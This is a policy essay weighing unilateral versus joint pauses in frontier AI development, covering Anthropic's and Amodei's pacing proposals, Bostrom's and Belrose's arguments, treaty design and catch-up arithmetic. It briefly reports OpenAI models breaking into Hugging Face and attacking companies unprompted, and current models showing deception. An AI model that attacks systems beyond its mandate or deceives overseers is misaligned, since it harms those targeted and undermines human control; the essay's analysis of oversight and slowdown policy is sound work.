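These figures measure whether a model will help with harmful requests. They are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would lose control of a far stronger system, which is what many supporters of a pause fear most. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, an American company. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it criticises and would benefit from the tighter export controls it recommends, though the government's test results don't depend on Anthropic's judgement.

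A leader that pauses could use up its lead and create the neck-and-neck race it was trying to avoid. Anthropic thinks such a race makes everyone less careful, because companies rush out new models and governments become reluctant to regulate. The risk remains under the usual proposal that a leader stop while its lead lasts and start again before a rival overtakes it. Anthropic would rather widen the American lead to between 12 and 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation.

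That is a good reason not to give up a lead of a few months carelessly. But a lead provides time for safety work only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. If export controls produced a two-year lead, the United States could give up a year and still have the minimum lead that Anthropic hopes for. Anthropic's argument may therefore be a stronger case for what a country should do before it slows down than for never slowing down.

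### An authoritarian state gains power

A foreign lead could be dangerous even if the foreign systems worked as intended. Anthropic says that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It also says that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks by itself.

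President Trump makes a shorter version of this argument. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that laboratories should answer for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Qi (2026) reported Bessent's and Johnson's remarks from Reuters stories in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

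Trump also denies that AI poses much danger. Garekar reports that he called the AI companies' concerns "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down even with China's agreement, so this part of Trump's position isn't really an objection to acting alone. Amodei, by contrast, warns against unilateral American delays but would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

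David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, objects to government restrictions but not to a company restraining itself. In September he wrote that if the laboratories' unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to slow down, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and noted that they could face enormous liability for a damaging cyberattack. His position is awkward for a company that asks the government to act first.

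The White House has also restricted American models unilaterally. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It had no AI safety law to rely on, so it used export-control law. Anthropic could presumably continue its research during the ban, so this was much milder than a pause in development. But the administration accepted that an American model could be dangerous enough to restrict without waiting for China to do the same.

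The best reply to the fear of Chinese dominance is that racing also threatens American security. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States might lose the race, start a war or lose control of the winning system. They think a race would make war more likely by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win. A government that expected its rival to pull far ahead might strike before that happened, even if its fear was mistaken.

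A country that paused alone could itself come to fear being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues' case for restraint is therefore much stronger if China is not trying to race to superintelligence, and they say it does not yet appear to be. Anthropic disagrees about China's intentions, but it too rejects the idea that there is a point after which one side has conclusively won. If there is no such point, a few months' delay would set the United States back but not defeat it, and the country would have a chance to respond if it had misjudged China.

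An older version of the objection compares AI with biological weapons. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, written in 2023 by Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, cites the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against these weapons and raced to develop them. The example is a fair warning that a rival may continue in secret, but it doesn't show that the United States would have been safer with its own biological arsenal, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that paused AI would likewise need some other way to deter a rival from using AI against it.

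### Defenders lose their tools

In August 2026, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* described restrictions on American AI as unilateral disarmament, which "does not work, especially for a country already under attack". The article was referring to cyberattacks, and said that Chinese hackers had already used an open-weight hacking model against Taiwanese government websites. It argued that no sane leader would give up advanced security tools in the hope that someone else would punish the attacker. It singled out a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would forbid building more AI computing power in the United States.

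AI helps defenders. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. But a pause in training would not have taken the model away from them. Disarming means giving up weapons one already has, and a country that stops training new models keeps its old ones and can still use them to find and repair flaws. "Disarmament" is a better description of the Sanders and Casar bill, whose ban on possession could cover existing models that are good at hacking.

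Defenders do lose the next generation of tools in a pause. This matters most if a rival keeps working and attackers get its better model first. Until then, a halt by the leader also denies attackers a stronger model to steal or distil. A restriction could also exempt defensive work, or allow companies to give new models only to defenders, as Anthropic did in April. Exemptions would make the restriction harder to enforce, because a model that finds vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for attackers.

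Bostrom makes the related point that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI that better AI might have reduced. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a way to calculate this added danger. Suppose existing systems initially pose a danger *w* each month, and safety knowledge reduces that danger at a monthly rate *m*. After *u* months of a pause, the monthly danger has fallen to *w*e^(−*mu*), so a pause of *d* months adds *w*(1 − e^(−*md*))/*m* in total. If *m* were 10%, a twelve-month pause would add only as much danger as about seven months at the initial rate. Delay is worthwhile as long as what the developer learns each month reduces future danger by more than that month of waiting adds.

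In this model, AI capabilities don't advance during the pause, so no system more dangerous than existing ones appears. An actor that pauses alone can't count on this. It faces danger both from existing systems and from whatever its rivals build in the meantime, although its own research may help protect against both.

### Safety researchers fall behind

Belrose's main objection to a pause, made in 2023, was that it would make safety research worse. Researchers improve AI by trying a method, seeing how the model misbehaves and correcting it, and a pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose cited the years before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, most of which Belrose considered useless or misleading. Belrose also doubted that anyone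 could continue safety research while stopping work on capabilities, because methods that made models follow instructions also made them more useful.

Two of Belrose's premises now look much weaker. The first was that researchers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", which implied that they had little left to learn from existing models. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack, and researchers could study why without training anything stronger. The second was that a pause would limit researchers to models at GPT-4's level. A pause that began now would leave them with far better models, including some that can do much of the research themselves. Belrose is still right that nobody can test a safety method on a system that doesn't exist, so safety work would probably become less productive the longer a pause lasted.

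Bostrom uses the same consideration to decide when to pause. He expects safety work to speed up sharply once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. Progress might be fastest for weeks or months, then slower but still rapid for about a year, after which he expects diminishing returns. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful.

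A company that pauses alone will also soon lose access to the strongest models, because they will belong to rivals with little reason to share them. In a joint pause, its researchers would still have models as strong as anyone's. A long solo pause is therefore unattractive for safety research. A short one at the right moment is easier to defend, because the period Bostrom considers most productive for this research is about as long as the leads companies now have over their rivals.

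Bostrom considers a front-runner's decision to use up its own lead by pausing "relatively attractive" compared with other kinds of pause, because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He worries more about a government moratorium, which might last too long, or might exempt national security and so push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. Bostrom gives more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, but many of them apply less to a leading company that acts alone than to a government or an international agreement.

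### A more sudden jump afterwards

Stopping the training of AI models does not stop chips from improving. When Belrose was writing, the computing power a dollar could buy had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty. If the government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use that extra power immediately, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its mistakes. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang. Bostrom thinks that better algorithms could add to it and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

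The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, a dollar buys only about 15% more computing power after six months and 32% more after a year. The real increase would be larger because companies would also buy more chips, but it would still be far smaller than the increase over a decade. Belrose also assumed that a realistic pause would not restrict hardware, which is no longer a safe assumption because the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop new construction.

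Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it, because developers get smaller returns from each increase in computing power. AI's growing role in AI research makes this less certain. If progress speeds up even without a pause, limiting automated research could make it more gradual. Belrose's reasons for fearing sudden progress would then favour at least some restrictions.

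A worldwide overhang is also unlikely if only one actor stops, because its rivals continue to use new chips and methods as they appear. The danger is mostly at the laboratory that paused, which will be under pressure to catch up when it resumes and may go straight to a much stronger model without having studied the ones in between. Belrose predicted that governments would similarly be tempted to lift a national pause hastily as rivals approached. A company or government could commit in advance to resuming in stages, but that commitment would be hardest to keep when a rival was about to overtake it.

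### Medical and economic benefits come late

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole had served on an AI commission organised by the US Chamber of Commerce. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic told them about using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early and to find treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The three warned that a pause could delay or prevent such advances. They also expected AI to make energy cheaper to generate and store, for example by making nuclear reactors more efficient.

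Most restrictions under discussion in 2026 would let hospitals keep using the AI they have, and would mainly delay treatments that depend on models nobody has trained yet. But those treatments could be far more valuable than today's, and people who die during a delay will never benefit from them.

The number of deaths gives a rough idea of the harm. About 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a web page whose figures are newer than its date. Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2026) takes these figures from the United Nations' 2024 population estimates and projections.

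If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths each year, a restriction that delays it by one year would result in 31.5 million additional deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so the expected lives saved would equal the lives lost if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by 0.38 percentage points (31.5 million divided by 8.2 billion), for example from 10% to 9.62%. If AI's benefits spread slowly, the additional deaths would come later but be no fewer, because the whole process would start a year late.

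| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost if AI arrives a year late | Risk reduction needed for a year's delay | Risk reduction needed for three months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 million | 0.08 points | 0.02 points |
| 50% | 31.5 million | 0.38 points | 0.10 points |
| 100% | 63 million | 0.77 points | 0.19 points |

This limits who can consistently favour a year's delay for the sake of people alive today. Someone who thinks AI would prevent half of all deaths, and that the total risk of extinction is below 0.38%, should reject the delay even if it eliminated the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% needs to believe only that a year of safety work would remove about a fiftieth of it to favour the delay.

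The calculation gives every death equal weight and leaves out future generations. Many of the people who die each year are old, so an ordinary medical advance might give them only a few more years, while extinction would take decades from most people. Adjusting for this would make delay look better, as would counting future people. Counting just one future person for each person now alive would halve the required reductions.

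### Bostrom's calculation and its critics

Bostrom considers only existing people but assumes that AI would do much more for them. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, that average might rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42.

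The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it does not apply to a decision about a year's pause. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety work gradually lowers the risk. If *p* is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *a* and *b* the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the optimal delay is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*a* + *r*)/(*a* − *b*)], or zero if that is negative. Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting achieves little when it is very slow.

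One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of short delays. He gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because this produces an average of 40 remaining years. But it also implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the UN figure, because most people alive today are not close to death. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about eight months. With the current death rate of 0.77%, it gives about eleven years. The right answer on his other assumptions would be somewhat shorter, since the people alive today would age, but it would still be years rather than months.

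In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom raises a more basic objection, that Bostrom leaves out what people want. Many care about future generations. Haggstrom thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated moral question and did not, all things considered, endorse looking only at existing people.

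Haggstrom's point about consent is a strong argument against a laboratory deciding for everybody, but a delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom notes that old or seriously ill people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, because they may not survive a long wait. A worldwide vote could show which policy most people preferred, but it would not remove the harm to the minority.

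### When only part of the field slows down

All these calculations assume that a year's restriction delays AI by a year. If one actor stops and its rivals continue, the benefits might arrive only three months late. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the number of lives lost to the delay then falls to 7.9 million, and the restriction needs to reduce risk by only 0.10 percentage points to break even. But a restriction by one actor will probably also reduce risk by less.

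Suppose a year's delay across the whole field would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The delay must lower the risk by 0.38 points to break even, so its net benefit is 0.62 points. If a unilateral pause produces a quarter of the delay and a quarter of the safety benefit, its net benefit is about 0.15 points, and it does more harm than good if giving the lead to a less careful developer raises the risk by more than that. If the pause delayed the field by one month, an increase of about 0.05 points would cancel the benefit.

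A lone pause could do better than this if the developer spent the whole year making its own system safer and still built the first truly dangerous one. It would do worse if the year's work mostly improved a system that was too far behind to matter. If rivals made up all the lost time, the pause would not delay any cures, so its value would depend entirely on whether the change of leader made a catastrophe more or less likely.

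## The case for slowing down only together

Several objections to slowing down alone lose their force if rivals slow down too. No careless laboratory takes the lead, and safety researchers can keep working on models as capable as anyone's. Many of the best-known advocates of a pause therefore want a joint one, and some resent being attacked for a unilateral pause they never proposed.

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause keeps proposing a verified agreement with China, and an opponent keeps answering that America must not pause unilaterally. The supporter eventually quotes three advocates. The most famous, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in his book that he was not asking any one country to give up AI research while others overtook it. He wants major powers to say they are willing to stop, and enough of them to do so that no country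 would be disadvantaged by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests for a pause, described a sequence of agreements and pointed out that no step was a unilateral American pause.

The third advocate, the campaign group PauseAI, takes a less clear-cut position. The dialogue quotes it as "primarily" asking for an international pause, under a treaty that China would also have to sign. But in the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI wrote that individual countries "can and should" pause now, especially the United States, or California in particular. It added that nobody could expect a country or company to risk its competitive advantage for long if others did not stop, so only a global pause would last. PauseAI thus supports a unilateral pause as a first step, while Krueger does not propose one.

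The supporter in the dialogue says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and challenges the opponent to name someone who does. By the autumn of 2026, an opponent could easily name Sanders and Casar, who had introduced a bill to stop American development of advanced AI without waiting for any other country, or Irving, who wanted a company to stop first and see whether others followed. But Yudkowsky and Krueger do not call for acting alone, and critics who treat every call for a pause as unilateral are wrong about them.

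### The employees' letter

People who build frontier models took a milder position in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures, while Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later.

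The signers wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may need the option to slow down and gain time, but competitive pressure discourages each company and country from doing so alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the American government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

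They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which allowed people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that it was prudent to build the trust and infrastructure to impose one at short notice. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing any stop. Leo Gao, a fourth, argued most directly for joint action, saying that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so survival depends on coordination.

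The signers were a small minority of their companies' staff. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses employee numbers from LinkedIn. But the signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several of Anthropic's founders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing, and a slowdown that depends on every frontier company would need its agreement too.

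Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, found the letter too soft. By his account, experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential to improve commutes. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. This is probably true, but it also makes the number of signatures weak evidence of how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

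### How a conditional commitment works

Anthropic had gone a little further in June, when it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a statement is easily reported as a call for a pause, as in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). To turn it into a commitment that could take effect, Anthropic would have to specify who must join, what triggers the limit, who checks compliance, and when the limit ends.

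An arrangement with too few members can let someone outside it take the lead, but with too many, one reluctant party can block the whole thing. The phrase "other developers near the frontier" leaves it unclear whether, say, a Chinese company six months behind has to join. Mowshowitz's post on the letter includes the suggestion that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

A commitment to slow down can depend on others agreeing to do the same, as in Anthropic's statement, or on evidence of danger. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a treaty that combines the two. Presidents Trump and Xi would sign it now, but it would restrict development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A government that thinks today's AI is harmless could sign without changing anything its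 companies do. Later, the two sides would have to agree that a model had reached the threshold, which would be difficult because whichever country was ahead would have the most to lose by admitting it.

The signers of the July letter said the tools for checking compliance don't exist. Before a US-China meeting on AI in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that an agreement requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. Two governments that both fear losing control of AI have a common reason to slow down. But each would still need to see what the other was doing, because a government that believes its rival is cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

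People who propose limits on AI have paid least attention to how those limits should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines arms-control and environmental treaties and finds none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it has served its purpose. Most instead specify how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and compares several rules for raising the cap. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers can spend the last months preparing to race. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the cap a reason to cause an accident. Tying the cap to progress in safety research would track the danger best, but experts don't agree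 on how much progress is enough.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing its limits. If the countries could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the other members would have time to respond before the outsider could begin training.

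That reasoning works only if the outsider has to build its data centre openly. A member that had secretly prepared one could be ready to train on the day it gave notice, or could train without giving notice. Withdrawal clauses also cause disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still do not accept that it has left. But without a way to withdraw, a government might refuse to join, or might break the agreement when it felt threatened.

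### Krueger's sequence

Under Krueger's proposal, company leaders would first agree to a conditional pause. The United States and China would then do the same, and an international pause would follow.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each promised to stop training frontier models if the other two stopped. No company would have to stop until all three had promised, and then they would have to stop together, so the first to promise would give up nothing while it waited. This removes the main reason for American companies not to go first, but the three would still be exposed to competitors that had made no promise, such as xAI and the Chinese laboratories. If they also made their pause conditional on those competitors, they would have to wait for governments to act.

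Competition law is another obstacle. Authorities usually treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as harmful to customers. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, named antitrust as one difficulty in coordinating a slowdown. It is safer for each company to say it would accept a legal limit on everybody than to make a private deal, but this returns the decision to the government.

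The agreement between the United States and China would matter most, because governments can bind companies that refuse to promise anything. Company promises would help bring it about by showing that a country's own industry would not fight the limits. A wider agreement would then be needed to stop developers from moving to third countries. Krueger focuses on America because he thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. If he is right, the sequence is most likely to stall in Washington, where the President has called the companies' concerns a hoax. The four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace by mid-September, but that endorsement was not a promise to stop when the others do.

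### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show deception and other misbehaviour, so he now thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

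Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the steps did not have to happen strictly in that order.

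Anthropic committed only to accepting evaluators, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. This was sensible to do alone, since evaluators reduce a company's lead much less than a pause would, and rivals are more likely to believe in a later limit if evaluators are already there to check it. But under this plan, any slowdown depended on others agreeing to it.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which had been absent from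 the July letter. The promises are voluntary and not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though the White House was considering whether to give them legal force.

A company could keep all these promises and train new models as fast as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more favourable, saying that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The outside audits do resemble his proposal, although an auditor may not have an employee's access. The Accord is evidence that rival companies will sign the same document, but weaker evidence that they will accept a common limit.

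### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes legislation for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule for pacing the frontier as a whole.

The newsletter commentary *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) explains what these would involve. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, not only when they released it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block internal training as well as releases. These evaluators would work like the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

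Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's similar rule would make companies wait nine months. Under either rule, researchers could keep working with older models, so a 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days. The wait would make the most difference if each new model greatly sped up work on its successor, which is the situation Amodei fears.

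In September, Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of frontier development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that combining thresholds with the power to block training would come close to requiring a licence to train. An agency could stop a model before it existed, even if there was no immediate danger. This would be a much stronger restriction than the waiting period, though its strength would depend on where the agency set the thresholds and whether it could predict a model's abilities before training.

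Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But his proposed law would restrict American companies before China had agreed to anything. The slowdown would be joint for Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google would be under the same rules, but unilateral for the United States. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls. Amodei therefore insists on joint action for a pause but not for every limit, and would let a country give up a small part of its lead by acting alone.

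He also wants states to remain free to pass laws stricter than the federal one, and thinks a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the President would still have to sign any federal bill.

### When everyone waits for everyone else

If every company and government will slow down only if the others do, all of them may keep racing even if they sincerely want to stop. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The Center for American Progress warned that important groups might not engage with the idea until the American or Chinese government made it a priority.

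Defenders of joint action can reply that conditional promises can break this deadlock if they are precise. If Anthropic promises to stop when OpenAI promises to stop, and OpenAI makes the same promise about Anthropic, each promise meets the other's condition and neither company has to act first. The deadlock persists when each company says only that it would like a slowdown if others were willing, because nobody can tell what would count as willingness.

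A company that insists on joint limits can also do much of the preparation alone. It can admit inspectors and fund verification research before anyone agrees to slow down, as the signers of the July letter wanted governments to do. Under Irving's plan, which goes further, a long pause must still be mutual, but the company pauses first instead of racing while it waits to find out whether its rivals will join.

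The other danger is that the condition is so hard to meet that the firm never has to act on its promise. A month after Anthropic made its conditional statement, its chief executive signed a letter saying the world lacked the tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. If both statements were right, nobody could have held Anthropic to its promise that summer, and it could appear cautious without giving anything up.

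This doesn't show that the promise was insincere, since Yudkowsky's condition is harder to meet than Anthropic's and he has no AI model to sell. A better test is whether those who set a condition work to make it achievable. Anthropic does fairly well on this test, since it has let evaluators in and is asking for a law that would allow an agency to stop the company's training runs. OpenAI's leaders did less in an essay they published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to Parekh, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. That leaves it unclear when the limits would begin or who would notice if a company broke them.

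Besides delaying the training of its next model, Anthropic has adopted a version of the speed limit without waiting for a law. For the first 14 days, it will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though it may use it for safety and security work. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei recommends for everybody. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint he thinks competition prevents. The 14-day wait also shows that Anthropic can do something alone, so a company that says it can do nothing until others agree needs to explain why it can't wait even two weeks.

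### Who should set the pace

Even a well-designed condition for slowing down may suit the company that wrote it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A joint slowdown then could protect its position, even if Amodei's fears were genuine.

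The charge fits the White House Accord better than it fits Amodei's November proposal. Under the Accord, companies largely supervise themselves. Amodei wants a public agency with power over his company, liability on top of regulation, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. A company that only wanted to protect itself would not normally request any of these. His rules would also spare small competitors until they approached the frontier. But a company with a large safety staff would pass his thresholds more easily than a rival that was catching up. He has also decided against a cap on computing power, which could have limited Anthropic's own growth.

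Self-interest can also influence which options a company considers, without anyone being dishonest. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the proposed law, thinks Amodei has to believe that careful work can make the risks acceptably small, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to set a good example makes no sense. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise applies whatever rivals do, but Anthropic itself would judge whether AI can be built safely, and its whole business depends on the answer.

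Some people inside the industry agree, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter. He wrote that decisions about the pace of progress belong to democratic processes rather than individual laboratories. He would begin by requiring companies to tell the public more about their training runs, internal use of models and safeguards. Legislators need that information because companies know far more than they do about how fast AI is improving. With it, they could take up Amodei's idea of a waiting period and ask independent experts whether nine months would be safer than his 60 to 90 days.

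## How far one actor's pause slows the whole field

When a country or company pauses alone, it delays a dangerous capability only until someone else develops it. The length of the delay depends on how far ahead the pausing actor was, how much of its followers' progress comes from its work, and how long the pause lasts.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose a follower is L months behind the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less to copy and moves at a fraction d of its normal speed, so it catches up after L/d months. A follower six months behind and slowed to half speed takes a year to catch up.

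The follower stays slow after it catches up, because it then has nobody to copy. Suppose the leader would have reached some capability in X months had it not paused. If the leader never restarts, a follower L months behind must cover L + X months of progress at d times the leader's speed, so the capability arrives (L + X)/d − X months late. With L = 6, d = 0.5 and X = 6, it arrives after 24 months instead of six, a delay of 18 months.

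| Lead (L) | Follower's speed (d) | Follower catches up after | Delay to a capability six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 month | 1 month |
| 3 months | 1/2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1/2 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 1/3 | 18 months | 30 months |

The first row fits a single company whose nearest rival is a month behind and does its own research. Its pause delays every future capability by a month, however far off that capability is. The delay would be longer if the company were also improving faster than its rivals. The blogger scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026) that Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even leaving out Mythos Preview, and OpenAI 14. If those rates held and OpenAI was a month behind, a permanent halt by Anthropic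 would add about three months to the wait for a capability that was six months away.

Most proposals expect the leader to restart. If it resumes its old speed, the field's delay is the length of the pause or the figure in the table's last column, whichever is smaller. The leader loses less of its lead when its followers depend on it more. For example, a country with a six-month lead over a follower that slows to half speed without it could stop for three months, delay the field by three months and lose only a month and a half of its lead. If the follower needed nothing from it, the country would lose three months of its lead.

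### How long the American lead is

The AI Futures Project estimates that America's raw lead is four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt. Together, these estimates imply that Chinese progress would slow to between a third and two thirds of its normal speed. Both are the group's judgement. Others have measured the lead, but usually in a way that doesn't quite answer the question.

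As scaling01 explains, there are two gaps between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap matters more for a pause, but it is a forecast, so most published figures are for the backward-looking one.

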